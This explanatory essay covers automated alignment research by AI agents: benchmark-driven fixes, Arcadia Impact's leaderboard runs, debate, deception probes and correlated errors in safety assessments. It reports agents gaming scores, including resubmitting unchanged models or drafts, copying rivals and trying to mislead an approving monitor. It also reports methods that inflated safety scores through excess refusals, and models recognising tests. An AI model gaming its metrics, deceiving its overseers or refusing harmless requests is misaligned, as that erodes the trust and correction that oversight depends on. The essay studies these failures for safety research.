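The evaluator also tests general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and disqualifies a method that clearly damages any of them. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. According to the study, the check "rules out a collapse" but does not show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic's summary of the study is therefore too strong in describing the fixes as not degrading capabilities.

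Agents repeat this loop for up to 48 hours. The researchers then run a benchmark that the agents never knew about and an audit with Petri. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation.

Much of the human work went into choosing the benchmarks. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. At four to six benchmarks per failure, that comes to some 2,000 to 3,000 items. Looking once at each of the agents' 1,601 methods would take about as much reading, but the benchmarks can also grade every later method.

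### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing improved behaviour in almost all the Petri audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

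The number of benchmarks mattered a lot. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes) with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the agents had not used, the same method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks had the same problem, with almost no average gain on the tests they had not used.

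In two further runs, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in larger models, scored by Petri. The researchers anticipated that a model could look safer just by refusing more requests, so they disqualified methods that increased refusals of harmless ones. In one run, the highest-scoring method reached 48 but failed this check, and the best permitted method reached 22. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 had made the model refuse too much. Without the check, the team would have chosen an unhelpful model based on its score.

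To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model calls, and a researcher cost \$150 an hour.

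However, the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs about 150 times. Anthropic therefore does not treat this as a direct contest. On deception, the human proposals closed only 20% of the gap on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method just 20% ahead of the best human one. The central idea of both methods was to train the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agents' advantage may have come mostly from trial and error. That still supports using agents, since they can do trial and error cheaply. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

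After the runs, another AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that more determined ones might succeed.

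In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released model closed 72%. Petri was used for both the score that Sonnet was trying to raise and the final comparison, so this result lacks the independent test that the smaller experiments had.

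### The luck in a top score

A winning score tends to be too high even when nobody cheats, because picking the top score favours methods that got lucky. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving updates to AI models, explains that a test score is unbiased for one model chosen in advance, but that the highest of many noisy scores is not.

If 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above its true value. The benchmarks in the ten-failures study have around 200 questions each. For a model that answers half of them correctly, one standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so the winner would look about nine points better than it is. The bias grows slowly with the number of methods, from 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten to 3.2 for the best of a thousand.

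The bias shrinks when the methods differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the noise, the winner is about 1.9 standard deviations better than average, and its score exaggerates this by another 1.9. The bias also shrinks when all candidates answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises every score together. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the bias in their own software, which tried dozens of prediction models and reported the best test score. It was at most 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what a simple formula had predicted. The comparison with human researchers is also uneven, because the agents had about 150 attempts per failure and the humans had about four. The best of four equally good methods gains only one standard deviation from luck.

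A team can remove this bias by choosing a method first and then scoring it once on data that played no part in the search. The new score may still be high or low by chance, but it is right on average because the luck that helped the method win does not carry over. If the team instead tries its top three methods on the new data and reports the best score, up to 0.85 standard deviations of bias return. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they treat Petri as the real test of the one they chose.

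Testing an agent's result on data it never saw can drastically correct the apparent gain. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models that guided the search fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model that the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the agent had apparently made no progress on predicting scores for new models.

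Picking from more candidates can make the result worse. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), researchers collected many independent agent-written solutions to a genetics problem and picked the one that scored best on a small test. In one collection, the larger the sample, the worse the winner did on the full benchmark, because a badly flawed solution had the highest score on the small test. In another collection without such a solution, larger samples helped.

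Chen and colleagues also checked how well their scores predicted behaviour in audits, using four methods from across the ranking for each of two failures. Lower audit scores are safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle and top methods may have scored similarly because the small models were close to the safest behaviour they could learn, but eight methods are too few to be sure. On this evidence, the scores are more useful for discarding the bottom half of the methods than for finding the best of the top half.

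### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The strongest evidence against relying on scores comes from people who run such agents and read the logs. In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact published *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases. In each, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for up to about 16 hours and typically produced a couple of hundred submissions.

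To understand a run, the team relies mainly on a check-in partway through, when it copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model then rates the answers and the agent's behaviour on a scale from 0 (the agent cares only about the measurement) to 100 (it is pursuing what the researcher wanted). An agent could lie, so the team treats the ratings as clues.

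The first task was to teach a model groups of associated concepts, and the score rose steadily. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, at first thought that all the agents had done valuable work. Through the check-ins, the team found some exceptions. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly against the held-out metric. A third had decided that the metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance. The run still produced useful work.

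In the second case, agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that further training would not remove it. Their first methods achieved the highest possible score, so they invented harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers this its most successful run by far, and a repeat with one fewer agent went similarly. The team thinks that because the agents could no longer raise the score, they were free to work on what it was meant to measure.

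Checking that success was difficult because the agents' language had drifted. Late in the run, one agent wrote that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2". The team finds this drift in every run. A score therefore saves people less time than it is supposed to, since they still have to understand the winning method before they use it.

The third task had no natural metric. Agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and AI judges graded the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, and began resubmitting identical drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, altered the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. In a rerun with a different model and no interventions,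 the agents also ended up resubmitting the same drafts.

The team acknowledges that asking for evidence on only one side may have encouraged this behaviour. Three cases are also too few to show how common it is. In the ten-failures study, resubmission was the most common form of cheating but accounted for under 2% of methods. Noise in the AI judges' scores may explain part of the difference, since resubmitting helps only when scores vary between attempts.

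### What better metrics can fix

Better scoring would remove much of the reward for resubmission. A leaderboard could average all the scores a draft has received instead of keeping the highest, and a fresh test at the end would cancel any remaining luck. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) tested a similar remedy on agents that enter past machine-learning competitions. In earlier systems, agents reported their own scores on data splits they had chosen, and their results got worse over long runs. The new system calculated every score itself on fixed data whose answers the agents could not see, and used a separate set for the final choice. This raised the agents' average ranking by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72.

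The fixed scoring seems to have mattered more than the extra data, because the system did almost as well when it also used the search scores for the final choice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers had called overfitting was noise from inconsistent evaluation, but expect that real overfitting could appear as agents get more computing time. Their result supports the case for better metrics, but in a competition the score is the goal. The judge's grades for Arcadia's agents were noisy and also a poor substitute for what the researchers wanted. Averaging the grades would have made them steadier, but not a better measure of evidence.

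Frozen write-ups partly address the language problem by giving the reader one document in a standard form, which a monitor has already compared with the code. But the writing can still be unclear. The winning method for deception is titled "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", and its abstract is hard to follow even for someone who knows the field.

Better metrics are less of an answer to the second Arcadia run, because its agents did their best work after the metric had stopped guiding them. One successful task and its repeat are too little evidence to base a method on. A team could still try setting a threshold instead of a ranking, so that agents have no reason to keep trying to raise their score once they pass it.

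Other limits apply however good the scoring is. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their gains would survive extensive further training, and they describe both the benchmarks and the audits as stand-ins for behaviour in real use. Someone still has to judge, without a score, how well good results on them predict a deployed model's behaviour.

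## The case for expert judgement with AI help

Most sciences judge research without a single score. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was sound, whether the interpretation fits the other evidence, and what new results it predicts. Some alignment researchers think experts can judge most of an agent's work in the same way, with help from AI models. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues for this view in detail and explains where it might fail.

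### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith points out that an evaluator can examine an output or the process that produced it. Someone checking a string theory textbook could work through its claims or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most evaluations mix the two. A detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi relies partly on the story and partly on the fact that few suspects could invent one so good. If this suspect could invent such stories easily, the details would be much weaker evidence.

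When a human colleague submits a tidy report, the reviewer usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. But agents can write convincingly about work that failed, so reviewers need to examine the output more closely or find new evidence about how the agent did the work. They could study how agents perform on tasks that people can judge, or use tools that reveal part of a model's reasoning.

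How well people can judge an output depends on the field. Carlsmith thinks the natural sciences have a good record because scientists keep correcting their ideas through experiments and because people can check mathematics reliably. Much alignment research is also empirical. For example, researchers trained models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Such work is unusually easy to test, since researchers can rerun a model whenever they like, look inside it and do experiments at computer speed.

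Other alignment research is conceptual, which for Carlsmith means that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle it by the time someone has to judge it, so people can only think and argue about it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this definition because physicists could test its predictions. Theories of agency, overall safety strategies and descriptions of how future AI might cause harm often lack such tests. People have a weak record on similar questions in philosophy and futurism, where some disagreements last for generations. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work.

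Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other fields face the same problem. Companies that want AI to find drugs or plan strategy also have to judge outputs they can't grade with a score, so they have a reason to pay for better methods. But a failed training run wastes time and money, while a flawed safety argument could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The methods could also come too late if companies automate AI research long before they automate biology. And alignment experts already disagree about which human work in their field is good.

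### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains, probably including alignment research. The case for expert judgement with AI help rests largely on this claim. If it is true, people can gain a lot by letting AI produce the research and spending their own time evaluating it.

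Leike gave several kinds of evidence that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

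The closest comparison to alignment research comes from the NeurIPS conference. Leike estimates that a paper there takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. In an experiment where two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Most papers get rejected, so much of this agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, and Leike limits the conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

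Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to sign one's name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in them without a laboratory. A related objection is that some false claims are easy to make but hard to refute. For example, a critic might have to find a divisor to refute a claim that a large number is prime. Leike replied that reviewers can demand evidence and discard whatever lacks it. This is safe but wastes any sound work that an agent cannot explain.

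Leike repeated the claim in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, but has since become more specific about its limits. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though the team had devoted much of its 2025 supervision research to them. Leike suggested partly avoiding such tasks by working in the several areas where researchers can already measure progress. Elsewhere, researchers could write a detailed marking scheme and refine it until it is hard to game. Agents with poor taste could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones many times. In April, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Leike still expects evaluation to work, but relies more on scores and repetition than in 2022. Repetition may not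 help if copies of one model all make the same mistake.

### When people can step back

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, set two conditions under which a developer should let agents finish a piece of safety work without human oversight. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every skill the task requires. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way until the task is done.

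Clymer compares the agents with the human oversight that a developer would actually have, which may be poor. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do about 20 years of one person's work every day. Anyone who approves all of it can't be checking it properly, so little may be lost by removing that person.

Developers could test capability much as employers do, by questioning the agents, watching how often staff need to correct them, and checking what they can achieve over a long period. For the last test, a developer could leave two years of safety research out of a model's training data and see whether agents reproduce the results. The two papers that graders rejected in the CRUX experiment suggest that current agents would fail the capability condition for open-ended research.

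Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish. One argument for trusting the agents requires that their failures be no more correlated with each other than with those of the people they replace. Otherwise, a bad idea that a person would have noticed could spread through all the agents. This requirement is hard to meet because leading models often make the same mistakes.

### Track records and widening trust

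A team that is not ready to leave judgements to an agent can still learn when the agent is reliable. It can start with questions whose answers it knows and the agent does not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends. The team gives the agent the original question, blocks access to the published answer, and compares the agent's answer with the published one. It should keep a separate record for each kind of task, since an agent that writes good code may still interpret results badly.

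The same method can test reviewers. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty outputs without warning to see whether they noticed, though its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

Solved problems may differ from the ones that matter, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure whether a skill carries over to a task that can't be graded. Carlsmith replies that if researchers can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence about level 3. Leike was more cautious in 2022, warning that relying on this kind of generalisation without further evaluation amounts to "flying blind". He wanted people to keep some chance of checking every kind of work.

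A team can then use an agent's track record to decide how much of its work to check. The team might read everything a new agent produces until 59 outputs in a row are sound, which meets the 95% standard used earlier for audits. It could then read a random tenth. If the share of flawed outputs later rose to 20%, the team would catch about one flawed output in every 50 outputs produced and miss about nine, even if it spotted every flaw in the outputs it read. That may be acceptable for small experiments but not for evidence that a model is safe to release.

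Trusting an agent with harder work because it did well on easy work is risky. A team can reduce this risk by starting a new track record whenever the model or the type of task changes, and by raising the difficulty in small steps. Clymer hopes that agents can find and repair problems at each step, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a gentle push, but doesn't know whether the comparison holds.

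### Splitting claims and staging debates

Reviewers can also make a difficult claim easier to judge by dividing it. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems. Different people can work on these at the same time and test the answers with proofs or experiments. A reviewer of a single output can similarly list everything that must be true for its main claim to hold, then check each item with the most suitable method. Each part must meet a high standard, because five independent parts that are each 95% likely to be right have only a 77% chance of all being right.

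Some parts will still need judgement, such as how much a test reveals about a real model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting work into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research and that existing protocols cannot combine correlated evidence. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new string theory, however small the pieces. But Carlsmith's goal is more modest, because experts would be judging work at the level of the best human researchers.

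Debate can focus a judge's attention on the part of an answer most likely to be wrong. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and reply to each other, and a person or weaker model decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about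 the topic, which partly explains the low initial scores. The percentages for debate are consistent with a group of 92 people, so the final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant.

Debaters might also learn to exploit biases that judges share. One remedy is to use several judges. In the same study, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But the judges were not experts, and the debaters had not been trained to win.

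In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but it helped less consistently when the judge had all the information. A reviewer who has no time to read an agent's code and logs is in practice closer to the judge who couldn't see the text, so debaters who can quote from the code and logs may be useful.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped AI judges on coding and logic problems when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. Debate helped in the three pairs of models that met both conditions and had no effect in the other two. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so a team may not need a full debate. Five pairs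 are too few to establish a rule, and the study didn't cover fuzzy tasks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work together to check each other's reasoning rather than persuade the judge, and reported an average 12.9% gain in judge accuracy.

Whatever the format, critics are more useful when they find a problem than when they don't, because a person can check a specific objection but has no similar way to check a model's report of no problems.

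### From a probe result to an accepted finding

Suppose an agent reports that a probe can detect when a language model is being deceptive. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The agent reports an AUROC of 0.95, which means that if someone picks one deceptive and one honest response at random, the probe will give the deceptive one the higher score 95% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

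The reviewer first splits the claim into four conditions. The code must measure what the report describes, the responses labelled deceptive must be deceptive, the probe must detect deception rather than something that tends to accompany it, and the result must hold in the situations where people want to use the probe.

The code is the easiest part to check. Another agent can rerun it on new data while the reviewer checks how many versions the first agent tried. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, so an agent could get a high score by trying many prompts and reporting the best. They also found that matching probes to particular kinds of deception has much more potential than using one probe for all, so the reviewer should ask which kinds the agent tested.

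The labels require expert judgement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just have learned a reflex. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statements are sincere. The reviewer can ask for variations, such as changing what the listener knows to see whether the model changes its answer. Narrowing the claim from deception to false statements may be simpler, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes.

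Next, the reviewer asks a critic model what else could explain the score. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested three alternative explanations on eight probes from earlier research. To see whether a probe was detecting obedience instead of truth, they asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. They also made false answers more likely than true ones, and had models play characters who privately held false beliefs. Every probe failed at least one test.

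An ordinary held-out test can miss this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if a model always gives the answer its instructions prescribe, and that answer is always true, the data cannot show whether a probe has learned the truth or the prescribed answer. In one case, two probes had perfect scores on held-out examples of this kind, but on the same trials where the truth and the prescribed answer conflicted, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

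If the agent's probe fails the obedience test, the reviewer rejects the claim and the agent can try again with training data that separate truth from obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe this way, and it passed all three tests. The team might eventually accept that, in the models tested, the probe distinguishes true statements from false ones even during role-play. That finding would justify trying the probe as a monitor, but not yet citing it in an overall safety assessment as evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone.

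The reviewer's list of alternative explanations may be incomplete. Human researchers had published the eight earlier probes without finding all these weaknesses, and nobody knows what a fourth test would reveal. AI critics can easily suggest more tests, but an expert has to decide when the team has run enough.

### A track record for conceptual work

Experiments eventually exposed the problems with the probes. But a team may need to rely on an argument that a certain kind of future AI would seek power when no experiment can yet test it. The team can still collect evidence about whether an agent reasons well on similar questions.

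Forecasting gives the clearest record. A team can ask an agent about events that happened after its training data ended and compare its probabilities with the outcomes. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of 100 independent statements a 70% chance, usually between 61 and 79 of them will turn out true. A hundred forecasts can therefore expose serious overconfidence but not a small bias. Bowkis and colleagues suggest including related events, because an agent that treats them as independent will be too sure of its conclusions.

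Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those people catch the mistakes. Philosophers often agree on whether an objection is strong even when they disagree about the main question, so agents could build a track record on these narrower judgements. Researchers could build a simulation of a simple society, ask agents to predict what will happen in it or what a policy would do, and then run it to check the predictions.

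The history of alignment research could supply further questions. Debate, for example, began as a conceptual proposal and later became testable. A team could show an agent the early proposals without the later experiments and ask which ideas would work and why. In 2022, Leike suggested a more direct measure, whether specialists in a theoretical topic considered an AI's papers real progress on it.

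An agent's record of forecasts about next month and toy societies may reveal little about its judgement of systems more capable than any that exist, and specialists can agree and be wrong. Carlsmith replies that the immediate goal is research as good as that of top human experts, who could then do much more of it, and is cautiously optimistic that reaching it won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But Carlsmith also sees a reason for pessimism in how much people disagree, even about what counts as good conceptual work.

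## The case that undetected errors defeat the plan

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that when agents take over alignment research, experts could all accept work that is wrong, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. This would be worse than disagreement about what counts as good work, because experts who disagree at least know they have a problem.

The plan they criticise resembles those of Carlsmith, Clymer and Leike. Researchers build agents that can run experiments, then use them to produce an overall safety assessment of the next generation of agents. If the assessment is good enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, including on assessing their successors. People hand over more of the research each time. Each generation is meant to be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older agents can still work out how to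 make the newer ones safe.

Bowkis and colleagues define an overall safety assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). It can be a structured argument, a company's risk report or one person's judgement. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred models rated at 1% risk turns out to be unsafe. Nobody can check this directly, because a developer would need about 300 such models without a single failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

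A developer that can't find a way to make the next agent safe can at least stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a developer that fails and thinks it has succeeded. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers have to infer a powerful model's safety from proxies, such as honesty tests.
2. People make systematic errors when they judge how much a proxy reveals.
3. Agents trained on people's judgements learn these errors, and reviewers with the same blind spots let them through.
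4. The errors that survive review make the overall safety assessment too optimistic, so a developer may release an unsafe model in the belief that it is safe.

Developers get some direct evidence from ordinary use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came after the release, so a developer can rely on it only when a failure would be mild enough to learn from.

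The record of earlier models can partly fill the gap. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that the model probably had no dangerous hidden goals because earlier models built in much the same way had shown no sign of them. But it gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than any previous release had been. That jump was larger than the small steps hoped for in the plan.

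The claim that people judge such evidence badly rests mostly on history. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because people kept testing it. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has corrected itself less well. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a mistake in alignment research could go undetected until it causes a catastrophe. These cases show that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often this happens, and much of alignment research is as easy to test as physics. The dispute is about the last step, which is inferring from a set of experiments how a model will behave in use.

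### Why agents' errors might be harder to find

People's alignment research contains errors too, so the argument holds only if agents' errors are worse in some way. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that people will find agents' errors harder to catch.

One problem is optimisation pressure, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 55 and miss 45. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. The agent now makes 50 errors, of which reviewers catch about 14 and miss about 36. The training helped, since fewer errors get through, but reviewers now miss 73% of the errors instead of 45%. A team that judged the agent by the errors it caught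 would think the agent made about a quarter as many errors as before, when it actually made half as many.

Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, though probably under less pressure. The evidence that agents do this comes mostly from automatic scores, which Wen and colleagues' agents kept finding new ways to game. Bowkis and colleagues offer no similar measurement for research reports graded by people, so the effect is still a prediction for those reports.

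Agents may also make alien mistakes, which people would not make and so do not look for. Researchers have found, for example, that models can sometimes recognise their own writing. If a copy of a model writes the test scenarios for that model, the style alone might reveal that the scenario is a test. There was a hint of this problem in the CRUX experiment, where an expert mistook an agent's openly made poor choices for cherry-picking, a familiar human fault. But unfamiliar mistakes are not always hard to find. Once someone has noticed an agent revealing a test through a file name, a short program can check every later run for the same mistake. Researchers could test the problem directly by mixing real errors by agents and by people into the same set of papers and comparing how many of each kind reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite no such comparison.

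The best-supported part of this case today is that the agents' errors are correlated. Even models from different companies share many mistakes, and copies of one model also share their weights. But human researchers share textbooks and fashions too, and nobody has measured how much more alike the agents' errors are than human researchers' errors in alignment research.

The volume of research is also growing, which increases the total number of errors and pushes reviewers to read faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what companies have published about this. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. The monitors look for harmful behaviour rather than bad research, but the figures show how little of what agents do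 reaches a human reader.

Anthropic had this problem in July 2026, when it used agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for evidence that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later reported that, because of an agent's oversight, the search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in. The company found them in August while gathering material to share with METR for an outside review.

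The most speculative reason is that a method for aligning AI far more capable than people might depend on arguments that no person can follow. These arguments could involve new concepts, or rules of thumb that a model has learned from vast amounts of data. The Arcadia team found that current agents write things people struggle to understand, but the difficulty there was private shorthand, which someone could translate.

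All these errors would do more damage if agents also designed the metrics. People designed the metric that Wen and colleagues' agents tried to raise. If an agent had designed it with a hidden flaw, the flaw would affect every method that other agents optimised against it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually propose their own metrics and assemble the safety assessments, while people act like a funding body reading reports on its grants. Some of this has begun. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Agents also create material for testing models, then filter, summarise and analyse the results. People still decide whether to deploy a model.

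### When sound papers add up to a wrong answer

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Each paper leaves some uncertainty, and papers that share a method, a dataset or an assumption can all mislead in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming, and all assuming the same theory of why models behave as they do. They don't quantify the effect, but a simple calculation shows how large it can be.

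Suppose a safe model would produce a good result in each of ten papers, and an unsafe model would have a 50% chance of a good result in each. If the papers are independent, an unsafe model has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of ten good results. Ten good results would therefore seem to favour safety by 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that every paper would then look good regardless of the model. The probability that an unsafe model produces ten good results becomes

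0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.201

The evidence from the papers now favours safety by 1/0.201, or about 5 to 1, which is little more than two independent papers would provide. If the team initially thought the model had a 10% chance of being unsafe, the first calculation would reduce this to about 1 in 9,200, and the second to only about 1 in 46.

| Evidence, all of it good | Odds in favour of safety |
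|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 1,024 to 1 |
| Ten papers sharing an assumption that is 20% likely to be false | 5 to 1 |
| A hundred papers sharing that assumption | 5 to 1 |
| Ten papers sharing it, plus one that does not need it | 10 to 1 |
| Two groups of five papers, each with its own assumption that is 20% likely to be false | 20 to 1 |
| Ten papers sharing an assumption that is 1% likely to be false | 91 to 1 |

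Ninety more papers of the same kind add almost nothing, because the odds that the model is safe can never exceed 1/0.2. One paper that doesn't rely on the assumption doubles those odds. Testing the assumption itself and reducing the chance that it is false helps even more. If the model is unsafe despite ten good results, there is a 99.6% chance that the assumption has failed, so a reviewer with little time should start by checking the assumption.

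The reviewer first has to know that the assumption exists. Some links between results are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Results can be independent in every pair and still be linked as a group. For example, when you toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in every pair, but any two of them determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly, when a new model gains an ability that several papers had assumed it lacked.

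Banks made a similar mistake before 2008. They priced bundles of mortgages using data from years when house prices had mostly risen, so defaults seemed largely unrelated to one another. When prices fell across the United States, many of the loans defaulted at the same time.

Published safety assessments also rely on shared assumptions. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. Anthropic described its sources of evidence as "often independent". But both estimates draw on tests of how well the model can act covertly, so if those tests understate that ability, both estimates will be too low.

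Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report begins its case on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The concession is useful because readers then know which claim to examine most closely, but they still have no reliable figure for the chance that it is false.

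METR raised another possible shared cause in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. Models can sometimes tell they are being tested, and if they behave better as a result, a whole set of good results may be misleading at once. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

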